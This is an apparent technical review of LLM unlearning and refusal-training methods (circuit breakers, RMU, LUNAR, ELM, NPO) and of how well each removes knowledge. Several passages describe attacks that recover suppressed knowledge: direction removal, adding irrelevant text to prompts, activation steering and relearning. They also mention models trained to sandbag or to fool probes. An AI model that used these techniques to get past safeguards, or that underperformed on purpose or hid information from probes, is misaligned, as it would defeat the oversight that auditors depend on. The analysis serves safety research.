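Zou and colleagues took a few harmful requests and added the first words of a compliant answer to each. They ran the original and the rerouted model on the same text. For each token, at several layers, they plotted the cosine similarity between the two models' activations and the length of the activation vectors.

In Llama-3, little changed at layer 5. From layer 10 onward, the activations' cosine similarity and length changed sharply while the model was still processing the supplied text. Mistral behaved the same way on this kind of example. When Zou and colleagues disguised a key word in the supplied opening of the answer, the change came only after Mistral began generating text. Cosine similarity then fell only slightly, but the activations in the later layers became much longer.

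The loss trains cosine similarity to fall, so the drop mainly confirms that training worked and carried over to new text. The lack of change at layer 5 is more informative, because layers 0 to 5 also had LoRA adapters. The rerouted model apparently still processes harmful text much as the original does through the first layers, and something at or before layer 10 then starts the disruption.

The longer activations are harder to explain, since the loss ignores length. (Doubling h leaves the cosine as it was.) Sondej and Yang point out that training can lower the cosine simply by adding a large vector in some random direction. Suppose it adds a vector at right angles to h₀ and k times as long. Then

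cos(h, h₀) = 1 / √(1 + k²)

For k = 3 this is 0.32, and for k = 10 it is 0.10. The loss is then almost zero, but h still contains all of h₀ plus the added vector, much as in an RMU model. The gradient of the cosine is also always at right angles to h, so a small step along it makes h longer.

Sondej and Yang observed this growth in their experiments with the cosine loss. They replaced the cosine with the dot product h·h₀. Adding a vector at right angles to h₀ doesn't change this product, so training can lower it only by reducing the component of h along h₀. This version disrupted the model much less for the same amount of unlearning.

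An added long vector cannot explain everything in the plots, though. In another of Zou and colleagues' examples, the activations at layer 10 turned without getting much longer. An activation that turns by 90 degrees and keeps its length has no component left along h₀, so the model must have cancelled that component. This seems closer to removal, though whether any information is lost depends on how the cancellation differs from one text to another.

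### Two texts in two dimensions

Suppose the original activations on two harmful texts are (3, 1) and (3, −1). They share a large component, (3, 0), and differ only in the sign of the second coordinate.

RMU would push both activations toward a single target, such as (0, 10). Adding (−3, 10) to each would bring them close to that target, at (0, 11) and (0, 9). As in the earlier example, though, the loss reaches zero only if training also erases the difference between them.

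The rerouting loss has many more solutions. It is zero when the first text's new vector is at 90 degrees or more to (3, 1) and the second text's is at 90 degrees or more to (3, −1). The table gives three solutions. In all three, the average change lies along the first axis, so a difference in means would pick out that axis, and direction removal would set the first coordinate to zero.

| Outcome | First text | Second text | After direction removal |
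|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | not applicable |
| Same vector added to both | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |
| Separate turns | (1, −3) | (1, 3) | (0, −3) and (0, 3) |
| Both moved to one point | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |

Three different changes to the activations give the same rerouting loss. If training adds the same vector, (−4, 0), to both activations, direction removal puts each text back on its own side, and later layers could probably tell them apart again. If each activation turns separately, direction removal leaves each text on the other's side, although the information that distinguishes them is still there. If both activations move to one point, no operation on them can recover the difference.

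Adding one vector to the activations is a shortcut that reduces the RMU loss but leaves some of it, so continued training would still favor making the activations more alike. The same shortcut can bring the rerouting loss to zero, after which nothing pushes the activations closer together.

The shortcut works in the example because the two activations have so much in common, and real activations seem to as well. Sondej and Yang computed the weight update that would make a small Llama model forget the capital of France. The update disrupted the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, because the activations for the two facts were nearly alike, but it disrupted more distant facts only about 8% as strongly. For harmful texts on related subjects, one added vector could plausibly produce most of the change in direction.

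But the loss doesn't favor that solution. LoRA's addition to the weights starts at zero, so at the first step h equals h₀, the cosine is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. Small numerical differences presumably determine which way each activation first turns. Activations for similar texts will tend to turn together because the texts pass through the same weights, but a developer can't tell from the loss whether the activations for a thousand harmful texts share one new direction or are spread across fifty.

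### Random targets

Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with losses that have a random target. One of these, RMU's loss, did not converge on Llama-3. On Mistral, it converged and blocked more attacks than rerouting did, with an average attack success rate of 2.8% compared with 7.0%. It also did more damage to the model, which scored 7.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.5 for rerouting.

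They also tried drawing a new random vector at every training step. On Llama-3 this worked if all the vectors' entries were positive, though the attack success rate was higher than with rerouting (9.7% against 2.5%). Training failed if the vectors were centred at zero, probably because such vectors average out over many steps and give the activations no consistent direction to move in. Positive vectors, like those RMU draws, all point in broadly the same direction, so the model in effect learns to move toward their average even though the target changes at each step.

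If so, training a model with positive random vectors should almost automatically give it a single common direction. On Mistral, attacks against such a model succeeded 6.1% of the time, close to the 7.0% for rerouting. We therefore can't tell from attack success rates whether rerouted models also have a common direction.

### The missing direction-removal test

Direction removal would be the obvious way to test whether models trained with Zou and colleagues' method share RMU's removable signature, but no known published study has tried it. No known study has used probes to look for the lost knowledge in these models or broken the added disturbance down into features, either.

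Zou and colleagues came closest to testing whether the disturbance can be removed when they attacked the model's activations. They took pairs of harmful and harmless requests, found the main direction in which the activations of each pair differed, and used it to push the model toward complying. The original Llama-3 then complied with 91.2% of harmful requests and the rerouted one with 8.7%. This is fairly good evidence that turning off refusal does not turn off the circuit breaker. It is weaker evidence about whether the disturbance can be removed, because the direction came from requests, while the disturbance may only appear once an answer has begun. The attack also added a fixed amount of a vector, which is not the same as removing a component of unknown size.

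*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* examined Sondej and Yang's dot-product loss, which is closely related to rerouting but applies to the MLP outputs before they enter the residual stream. The study trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It computed the principal components of the original MLP outputs on the forget set (the directions along which they vary most) and measured how far unlearning had moved the outputs along each. Most of the change was in the first few components, as it was for RMU, gradient ascent and NPO.

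So the change appears to occupy few directions, which would make it a good candidate for direction removal. But the measurement doesn't show whether different texts moved the same way along those directions. In the separate turns in the table, for example, both activations move mostly along the second axis, on which the originals differ, but in opposite directions.

Sondej and Yang's full method would make an interesting comparison. Before each weight update, it removes the mean and the main directions of variation from the activations entering an MLP, and does likewise with the gradients. A weight change ΔW computed this way has almost no effect on the mean input m:

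ΔW · m ≈ 0

The direct effect of ΔW on its output, averaged over the forget set, is then also close to zero. A difference in means taken there would be small, leaving little to subtract, even if every individual activation had moved far. If direction removal worked on an ordinary rerouted model but failed on this one, that would be good evidence that a shared vector had been responsible.

### Representation Bending: rewarding a common direction

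Zou and colleagues suggested that later methods might send harmful activations somewhere more meaningful, such as toward refusal. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, do something of this sort. Their loss has four terms:

- half the length of the change in activations on safe text
- minus α times the length of the change on harmful answers
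- minus β times the average cosine similarity among the new activations on harmful requests
- plus γ times the difference between the old and new predictions on safe text

They found that training worked best on activations from layer 20 onward, again with LoRA.

The second term has no cutoff, so moving the activations further away always lowers the loss. The third term lowers the loss when activations on different harmful texts point the same way, which rerouting allows but does not encourage. Adding one long vector to all of them would improve both terms. For the two texts above, adding (0, 100) gives (3, 101) and (3, 99), which are almost parallel.

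The third term also includes harmful requests that the model refuses, and the first term keeps the activations on those refusals near their original values. The common direction should therefore end up close to the direction of the activations on refusals, as Yousefpour and colleagues intended.

The researchers used the logit lens to examine Llama-3's predictions at each layer as it responded to a request for a deceptive email. The original model wrote the email, and its predictions became confident in the later layers. The model trained with circuit breakers refused with high confidence. When the researchers forced its response to begin with the opening of the email, it continued with random tokens, which it predicted with low confidence.

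These plots show the behaviour clearly but reveal little about stored knowledge. The lens is unreliable where training has moved the representations, and here it has moved them in the late layers, where the predictions form. The example is also a poor test of forgetting, because writing a deceptive email takes hardly any knowledge that a model could lose.

Yousefpour and colleagues also compared activations on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The two groups were further apart in the model trained with circuit breakers, especially in later layers, and the researchers tentatively suggest that the "unsafe" region may be gone. But adding the same large vector to the activations for every harmful prompt would separate the groups just as well without removing anything.

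### LUNAR: a shift toward not knowing

*LUNAR* makes the added vector explicit. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) designed it mainly for privacy and tested it largely on made-up facts, such as the terms of contracts between fictitious companies. They wanted the model to say it doesn't know, rather than invent an answer or produce gibberish.

They begin with reference prompts that the original model already declines to answer. These can be harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. At one MLP, they compute

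r = mean output on reference prompts − mean output on the forget set

The training target for each forget-set token is its original output plus r, while retain-set tokens keep their original output as the target. Only the output matrix of that MLP changes. To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues look for answers that resemble a plain statement of not having the information, without an unrelated reason such as the question being dangerous.

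RMU has one target point for all forget-set activations. LUNAR gives each activation its own target, shifted by the same vector, so a perfect solution preserves every difference between them. Shen and colleagues also derive a formula for the best output matrix. If x stands for the firing strengths of the MLP's neurons and W for the old matrix, their formula implies, apart from a small regularization term, that

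new output = Wx + (v·x) r

The vector v is chosen so that v·x is as close as possible to 1 on the forget set and 0 on the retain set. It acts as a linear detector that switches r on. The new output still includes the full old output, Wx.

LUNAR also trains for something other than removal as defined earlier. When Shen and colleagues asked several models for the date of one of the fictitious contracts, the model retrained without the forget set made up a wrong date, while the LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the date. LUNAR's answer is clearly better for a user, but it differs from the retrained model's, even though Shen and colleagues describe imitating a retrained model as their goal.

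They reported that LUNAR withstood attacks by people with full access to the model. But in 2026, another researcher recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material from a model treated with LUNAR.

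## ELM: training the model to predict like a novice

ELM trains a model toward particular predictions, whereas RMU, rerouting and LUNAR train it toward or away from particular activations. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024, since revised) builds on the observation that a language model can act as a classifier. If a text opens by saying that an expert wrote it, the model changes the probabilities of the words that follow. Comparing those probabilities with the ones it gives when the text is attributed to a novice shows which words the model associates with expertise, and ELM trains the model to give those words lower probabilities.

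### The target distribution

Let p(x) be the original model's probability that the next token is x, given the text so far. Let n(x) be its probability when a prefix attributes the text to a novice in the topic, and e(x) its probability when the prefix attributes it to an expert. ELM's target is

target(x) = p(x) · (n(x) / e(x))^η / Z

The exponent η sets the strength of the effect. Z is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

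Bayes' rule explains the ratio. If we treat the prefix as a label for the text that follows, then

n(x) / e(x) = K · P(novice | text and x) / P(expert | text and x)

K is the same for every token, so it cancels when we divide by Z. This leaves the model's estimate of the odds that a text continuing with x came from a novice rather than an expert.

Suppose we want a model to forget geology, and its vocabulary has only three tokens. The text so far is "The lava cooled into".

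| Token | Original p | Expert e | Novice n | n/e | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| rock | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| stuff | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

For η = 1 the numerators are 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30, 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 and 0.10 × 4 = 0.40. Dividing each by their sum, 1.30, gives the target. "Basalt" falls from the most likely token to the least likely. If the two prefixes made no difference to any token, all the ratios would be 1 and the target would equal the original prediction.

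Gandikota and colleagues use η = 500. With an exponent that large, "stuff" gets practically all the probability in the example. If one token's ratio is only 1% higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is still multiplied by 1.01^500, or about 145. The target therefore reflects which token best distinguishes a novice from an expert more than how a novice would write, and it can favor a token that neither would be likely to use. They acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes makes little sense and that their change to the probabilities may be too aggressive.

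The training target also depends on how the original model imitates a novice. A model never trained on text about the topic might predict something quite different, so matching the target perfectly would not be removal as defined earlier.

### Three losses and a few early layers

Let q be the predictions of the model in training. ELM compares distributions using cross-entropy:

CE(a, b) = −Σ a(x) log b(x)

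For a fixed a, this is smallest when b equals a. The losses are

erase loss = average of CE(target, q) on forget-set text

retain loss = average of CE(p, q) on retain-set text

total loss = λ₁ · erase loss + λ₂ · retain loss + λ₃ · fluency loss

ELM includes the fluency loss because smaller models trained without it wrote gibberish about the erased topic. To compute it, Gandikota and colleagues take a prompt from the forget set and add a sentence calling the topic harmful and proposing a more enjoyable one. They generate a continuation using the target distribution, then train the model to predict the generated tokens. So besides making the model predict like a novice, ELM teaches it to change the subject, which a novice would have no particular reason to do. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly groups ELM with methods that teach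 a model to reject questions.

None of these losses has a term for activations, but the choice of which weights to train limits ELM's effect on them. In Zephyr-7B, Gandikota and colleagues trained only rank-4 LoRA additions in layers 4 to 7. Higher ranks gave no clear benefit, and later layers worked less well. When they trained the weights directly instead, WMDP-Bio fell further, to 25.4%, but MMLU dropped from 58.5% to 45.2%.

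Rank 4 is a tight restriction. LoRA adds BAx to the output of a matrix, and at rank 4, Ax is just four numbers. The addition depends on the input only through those four numbers. If all four are zero, the matrix gives the same output for that input as it did in the original model.

ELM and RMU change almost the same part of Zephyr-7B, and both leave the weights in layers 8 to 31 unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues chose early layers partly because previous research had traced factual knowledge to the early and middle layers. ELM may have damaged that knowledge or only stopped the model from retrieving it.

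The target matters, at least for biology. Replacing it with a random one lowered the WMDP-Bio score only to 57.9%, though the cybersecurity score still fell to 28.7%. In RMU, by contrast, a random direction worked as well as one meant to represent a novice.

### Scores and fluency on Zephyr-7B

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU and with RepNoise (representation noising), which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Lower is better in the last column.

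| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 6.6 | 25.0 |
| ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |

Reverse perplexity measures fluency. The researchers had each model write up to 500 tokens in response to WMDP questions, then measured how well another model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted the text. A perplexity of 10.9 means that Llama-3.1-8B's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among about 11 equally likely tokens.

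ELM and RMU score nearly the same on multiple-choice questions, but ELM produces much more predictable text. Its text is still less predictable than the original model's. Without the fluency loss, ELM's reverse perplexity rises to 29.8, worse than RMU's, so most of ELM's advantage on this model comes from that extra training and not from the novice target. Larger models did not need the fluency loss. Llama-3-70B trained without it fell from 82.4% to 32.1% on WMDP-Bio and still had a reverse perplexity of 4.3.

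Fluent text isn't always a sensible answer. In one published example, the ELM model responds to a question about a viral protein by drifting into computer viruses and then a video game. Reverse perplexity can't detect this, and it can also be misleadingly low. On Llama-3-8B, it was 9.1 for the original model, 4.5 for ELM and 4.1 for RMU, but neither method is likely to have improved the model's writing.

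### Probes and activation lengths

Gandikota and colleagues also looked for the knowledge inside the model by training linear probes at each layer to predict the correct answers, using Li and colleagues' set-up for RMU. Accuracy was near chance at every layer for both ELM and RMU, on biology and on cybersecurity. RepNoise retained some of the knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, where it had also scored highest on the questions. Gandikota and colleagues took the low probe accuracy as a sign of effective erasure.

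They also measured the length of the activations on forget-set text. Both ELM and RMU produced activations of abnormal length in the early layers. ELM's returned to normal in the middle layers, but RMU's stayed abnormal through all the remaining layers. They interpret this to mean that ELM alters the initial processing of the topic, when the model retrieves stored knowledge, and leaves the later production of text intact. They suspect that RMU's lasting disturbance makes its text incoherent.

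That seems a reasonable explanation of the difference in fluency, but we can learn little about erasure from an activation's length, because it reduces thousands of numbers to one. Two activations of the same length can point in completely different directions, and one may contain an answer that the other lacks.

The early disturbance can also persist in a later activation of normal length, because activations usually get longer as layers add to them. Suppose an activation has length 10 at layer 7, and ELM adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The new length is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, which is 41% above normal. If the rest of the activation has grown to length 100 by a later layer and is still at right angles to the added vector, the total length is √(100² + 10²), or about 100.5. This is only half a percent above normal, even though the whole added vector is still there.

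ELM's training also directly favours normal activations in the later layers. Layers 8 to 31 keep their original weights, so they can produce fluent text only if their input resembles what they received during the original training. Training that rewards fluent text therefore tends to produce activations that these layers can process, whether or not it removes any facts.

The probe results don't show that ELM removed the knowledge. Probes also found almost nothing in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, yet direction removal fully restored that model's accuracy.

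### Eight methods under altered prompts

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, reached the opposite conclusion about ELM. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They asked the WMDP-Bio questions in their original form and in many altered forms, including rewordings, translations and versions with irrelevant text added. They also used 100 MMLU questions (tinyMMLU) to check general ability.

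They scored the answers in two ways. Output accuracy treats the model's actual next token as its answer, even if that token isn't an answer letter. Logit accuracy uses whichever of the four letters has the highest logit, as Łucki and colleagues did.

The two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B failed in different ways on the original questions. The RMU model gave a valid letter 37% of the time. Its logit accuracy was 39% when it gave a valid letter and 25%, which is chance level, when it didn't. So in the latter cases, the letter scores contained no hidden answer either. The ELM model gave a valid letter about 90% of the time, but usually the wrong one. Both models had an overall logit accuracy of about 30%, compared with 66.5% for the original model.

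Most of the altered prompts made little difference. One addition of irrelevant text, however, raised the ELM model's output accuracy to 57.3% and its logit accuracy to 57.1%. The recovered gap is

(57.1 − 30.2) / (66.5 − 30.2) = 26.9 / 36.3 ≈ 0.74

Two other additions of irrelevant text raised logit accuracy only to about 40%. Testing the most effective addition separately with standard evaluation software gave 55.1%, so the figure depends somewhat on the procedure.

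The effect also appeared in ELM versions of other models. Logit accuracy rose from 28.9% to 47.2% for Mistral-7B and from 34.5% to 59.2% for Llama-3-8B. Based on Gandikota and colleagues' scores for the original models, these gains recover about 0.47 and 0.67 of the accuracy gap between the ELM versions and the originals.

Jang and colleagues applied the same addition to all eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives logit accuracy on WMDP-Bio for five of them, with their tinyMMLU scores on unaltered questions.

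| Method | Original questions | Irrelevant text added | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 53.3 |
| Representation rerouting | 32.4 | 32.3 | 58.5 |
| Gradient difference | 27.4 | 24.8 | 45.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 24.7 | 37.2 |

Scores for the other three methods changed by no more than four points, which shows that the added text doesn't simply make the questions easier. The text was also the same for every question, so the answers must have come from the ELM model's weights.

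Linear probes gave a matching result. They could recover the correct answers from the ELM model's activations when the irrelevant text was in place. Probes on the RMU model recovered nothing meaningful with or without that text.

Jang and colleagues conclude that ELM suppresses knowledge at the output but leaves it in the internal representations, while RMU removes knowledge more robustly. Their claim about ELM is partly right, but their claim about RMU doesn't follow, because a different prompt might still bring the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues had already altered the questions in a way that brought an RMU model's score within about two points of the original model's. ELM and RMU models each learn to react to certain features of the text, and a change that avoids ELM's triggers may not avoid RMU's.

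### Where ELM blocks the knowledge

Knowledge can certainly remain in a model's activations while having no effect on its output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proves this for the last step of the computation. Suppose that for some direction v the unembedding matrix W gives the same value for every token:

W(h + kv) = Wh + (kλ, kλ, …, kλ)

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model could encode any amount of information along v without affecting the output. The theorem also covers directions that, through W, affect the output only slightly. It shows that a model can store information this way, but not whether any particular unlearning method makes it do so.

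ELM doesn't seem to block the answer only at the output. If it did, probes in the middle layers should find the answer on the original questions too, but Gandikota and colleagues found probe accuracy near chance across the layers. Jang and colleagues also describe the irrelevant text as retrieving knowledge the model had obscured, and write elsewhere in the paper that suppression happens mainly in the representations.

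The two studies are consistent if, as with RMU, the answer is missing from the activations but not from the weights. On an ordinary WMDP question, ELM's additions in layers 4 to 7 could stop the later layers from retrieving the answer, so a probe would not find it. The irrelevant text could stop those additions from working, and the original later layers would then retrieve the answer as before.

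On this account, Gandikota and colleagues were right that the answer was missing from the activations they probed, but they went too far in treating that as erasure. The model still has the knowledge, as Jang and colleagues said, but it is blocked earlier than "at the output."

It is still unclear why one piece of irrelevant text works so much better than others. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way it splits into tokens might disrupt what ELM learned. Another possible explanation is the low rank of ELM's additions. Each addition responds to only four numbers computed from its input, and Gandikota and colleagues trained it on excerpts of at most 700 characters. Unfamiliar text in front of a question changes the activations at every later position through attention, which might push those four numbers outside the range where the addition works as intended. Recording the numbers with and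 without the text could test this.

On Zephyr-7B, the added text recovered 74% of the lost accuracy, and it is unclear why the other quarter or so didn't come back. ELM might have damaged some of the knowledge, or the text might have only partly switched off the block. The text might also have distracted the model, in which case the same text would lower the original model's accuracy too. Brief retraining has since restored all of the lost accuracy, which also counts against deep damage.

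### What a failed probe can and cannot show

A probe tests one combination of layer, token position, classifier type, labels and prompts. When it fails, it shows only that the information is missing in the form this probe could read, at that layer and position, on those prompts. In the ELM models, changing the prompt was enough to make the answers readable, with the same weights and the same type of probe.

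Results can also depend on the type of probe. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained a separate copy of the unembedding matrix at each layer to write out the answer in words. The researchers turned the WMDP-Bio questions into open questions, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest, and had a language model grade the answers for hazardous content. Li and colleagues' linear probes had found almost nothing in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, but under this test it leaked more than the NPO version, even though it had scored lower on multiple choice (31.2% against 42.5%).

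This suggests that multiple-choice probes miss some of what is in the activations. It isn't clear how much of the leakage was retained knowledge. The new matrix has a weight for every pair of vocabulary token and activation coordinate, so it can learn a lot about the subject from its own training examples. A grader may also give partial credit for plausible biology. Training the same kind of probe on a model that had never learned the material would show how much of the score comes from these two sources.

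Even a probe that works well in general can miss recoverable knowledge. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test that looks for a suspect's reaction to the true detail among decoys. For each question a model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto takes the model's activation at the end of each answer option and subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the right one. Averaging these differences over many questions gives a direction. On a new question, the option whose activation extends furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognizes.

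This readout still works despite several kinds of concealment. It identified the right answer 90% of the time in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained, with a form of circuit breaking, to underperform on purpose. But after RMU, its accuracy fell from 85% to 39% on another Gemma model, close to the 35% it reached on questions the model had never known, and from 91% to 46% on Zephyr-7B. Dingeto treats a fall to the level of unknown questions as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but acknowledges that light retraining can restore some of it.

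For RMU, that inference is too strong, because removing a direction can restore the knowledge without retraining. The readout probably showed correctly that the model did not recognize the answers on those prompts, but it could not show whether the model would recognize them once someone removed the disturbance. Dingeto did not test ELM, but the same objection would apply to a low reading there. Dingeto also showed that the readout can fail if someone trains a model to evade it.

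A probe can have low accuracy even when the information is still in the model. If a probe choosing between two labels gets every one wrong, reversing its answers makes them all correct. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained models to hide whether they had memorized a passage. A probe fitted after the training got almost every label wrong, although the two classes were still separable. An auditor who looked only for a low score would have concluded that the memory had been erased.

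## Gradient ascent and NPO: penalizing the text itself

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) train the model to make the forget-set text less likely. Unlike ELM, which trains the model toward replacement predictions, they don't specify what the model should predict instead or what its activations should look like. Any change in the activations is a side effect of this penalty, so researchers have had to measure how deep the change goes.

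### A loss with no floor

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss on a text s, which is −log p(s). Here p(s) is the probability of the whole text, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Gradient ascent reverses the sign:

gradient ascent loss = average of log p(s) on forget-set text

As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. The logarithm is about −2.3 for a probability of 0.1, about −6.9 for 0.001, and about −230 for 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So however unlikely the text already is, training can lower the loss further by making it even less likely.

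Gradient ascent also pushes harder on a token as the model gives it a lower probability. If p is the probability of the next token in the text and z is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities, the slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. That slope is 0.1 for a token the model predicts with 90% confidence and 0.99 for one it gives a 1% chance. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, write the same gradient as 1/p times the gradient of p, and blame the factor 1/p for most of the damage that gradient ascent does to the rest of the model.

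Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

gradient difference loss = average of log p(s) on forget-set text − λ · average of log p(s) on retain-set text

A common variant replaces the second term with the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's predictions on the retain set differ from the original model's. Both versions penalize damage to performance on the retain set, but the loss still has no lower bound because the forget term can keep falling.

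Lowering the probability of one text raises the probability of others. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" (0.90), "the" (0.08) or "Sydney" (0.02). A gradient ascent step lowers the score of "Canberra" and raises each other score by an amount proportional to its current probability. If the step acts directly on the scores and has size 5, the probabilities become 0.79, 0.17 and 0.03. Most of the lost probability goes to "the", which could begin "the city of Canberra".

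*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, warns that apparent success with gradient ascent or NPO may be redistribution of this kind rather than removal. It adds that gradient ascent doesn't reverse the original training, because that training made its updates at many different settings of the weights, whereas gradient ascent starts from the final ones.

### How NPO weakens its own push

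*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives its loss from direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget-set text as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Let p₀(s) be the original model's probability for the text, and let r = p(s)/p₀(s). Then

NPO loss = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

Since r^β is never negative, the loss can't fall below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound, which exists for any finite β above zero, with making NPO more stable. The bound alone wouldn't stop training, though, because the loss only reaches zero when p(s) does. What slows training down is the gradient. By the chain rule,

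gradient of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β) = (2/β) · β · r^β / (1 + r^β) · gradient of log r

The original model is fixed, so log r and log p(s) have the same gradient. NPO's gradient is therefore the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

| Probability relative to the original | w, β = 0.1 | w, β = 0.5 | w, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| r = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
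| r = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At the start, NPO's updates are as strong as gradient ascent's. With β = 1, they fall to 2% of that strength once the text is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The ratio r covers the whole text, so even a small β weakens the updates quickly on long texts. If every token in a 100-token text becomes half as likely, r is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the weight for β = 0.1 is about 0.002.

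The weight fails to limit NPO's updates at the start of training, because every text starts at r = 1, whether the original model had memorized it or barely learned it. *Simplicity Prevails*, which proposes a simpler version of NPO, criticizes it for this and for dividing the unlearning unevenly between easy and difficult texts.

### What the penalty does to activations

Both losses depend only on the model's predictions, but training still has to change the activations or the weights applied to them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* expresses RMU, gradient ascent and NPO in one framework, in which each loss pushes on the activations at a given layer. RMU specifies that push directly, while in gradient ascent and NPO it propagates back from the output through all the layers in between.

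At the last layer the push is easy to write down. Let u(x) be the unembedding matrix's vector for token x. Leaving aside the final rescaling, gradient ascent moves the activation in the direction

(average of u over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's probabilities) − u(next token in the text)

This moves the activation away from the vector for the token in the text and toward the vectors for the model's other guesses. The direction differs from token to token, whereas RMU uses the same target for every forget-set token. So neither gradient ascent nor NPO builds in one shared vector that a researcher could subtract. A shared component might still arise, because the tokens pass through the same weights. Experiments would need to test whether removing a direction recovers anything from such models.

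### How unlearning steps affect other abilities

Wang and colleagues wanted to measure how training on the forget set affects everything else the model can do. Their gradient effect, or G-effect, is a dot product:

G-effect = (gradient of the prediction loss on some data) · (gradient of the unlearning loss)

A training step of size η changes the weights by −η times the second gradient, so it changes the prediction loss by about −η times the G-effect. A negative G-effect means the step makes the model worse on the data used to measure that loss. The G-effect should be strongly negative for the forget set and zero or positive for everything else.

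Wang and colleagues computed it for Llama-2-7B as the model unlearned 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors in about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the value on the forget set fell to about −350,000, and the value on other data followed the same course, at a similar size. Values near zero late in training don't mean the model recovered, because the damage from each step adds up. The effect was strongest in the first third of the layers. It was also large in the unembedding matrix, where it did not fade. They suggest that this matrix was rescaling the scores to lower a loss that has no minimum.

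With NPO, the values were much smaller and faded sooner, and the unembedding matrix had almost no effect. NPO also tended to give more weight to texts whose unlearning did little harm elsewhere. But those texts also contributed less to the forgetting, so NPO does less damage partly because it unlearns less.

Wang and colleagues applied the same analysis to RMU, with the target placed at the 11th, 22nd or last layer, and found that forgetting similarly harmed other abilities, which reminded them of gradient ascent. The comparison is limited because they appear to have analysed RMU's forget loss without its heavily weighted retain loss. The G-effect also measures only changes in prediction loss, so it can't distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge.

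Wang and colleagues then compared the methods with a KL retain term added, scoring how much of a text the model still holds. Before unlearning, Llama-2-7B scored 0.83 on both the authors to be forgotten and those to be retained. Removing 10% of the authors with gradient ascent reduced both scores to zero. NPO left 0.14 for the forgotten authors and 0.13 for the retained ones, and RMU left 0.02 and 0.26. Wang and colleagues' own correction to gradient ascent gave the best balance, with 0.03 and 0.66. It multiplies each token's loss by a power of its probability, which cancels the factor 1/p. Much of the harm from gradient ascent therefore seems to come from lowering the probability of text that the model has already lost.

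### Measuring how far a model has moved

These scores don't show whether the knowledge is still inside the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used four measures to examine the model's activations and weights before unlearning, after it, and after a brief relearning phase.

PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal components of the original and changed models' activations. A value near 1 means the main axis of variation has barely changed direction.

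PCA shift measures how far the average activation has moved. Xu and colleagues record the average activation's position in the plane formed by the original model's first two principal components. The mean PCA distance is the distance between the old and new positions, averaged over all layers.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how texts relate to one another in two models' activations. For each model, it subtracts the average activation and puts the dot product of every pair of activations in a table. CKA is 1 if the two tables match up to a constant factor, and close to 0 if they have nothing in common.

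Fisher information measures how much the predictions depend on each weight. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight. If the values drop throughout a layer, small changes to its weights no longer affect the output much.

If unlearning adds the same vector to the activations on every forget-set text, as RMU largely does, PCA similarity and CKA won't change at that layer, because both subtract the average first. PCA shift will change, provided the vector has a component in the plane. A large shift may therefore reflect only a removable disturbance. A large fall in CKA is more serious because it means that the differences between texts, which later layers rely on, have changed.

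### One request and a hundred requests

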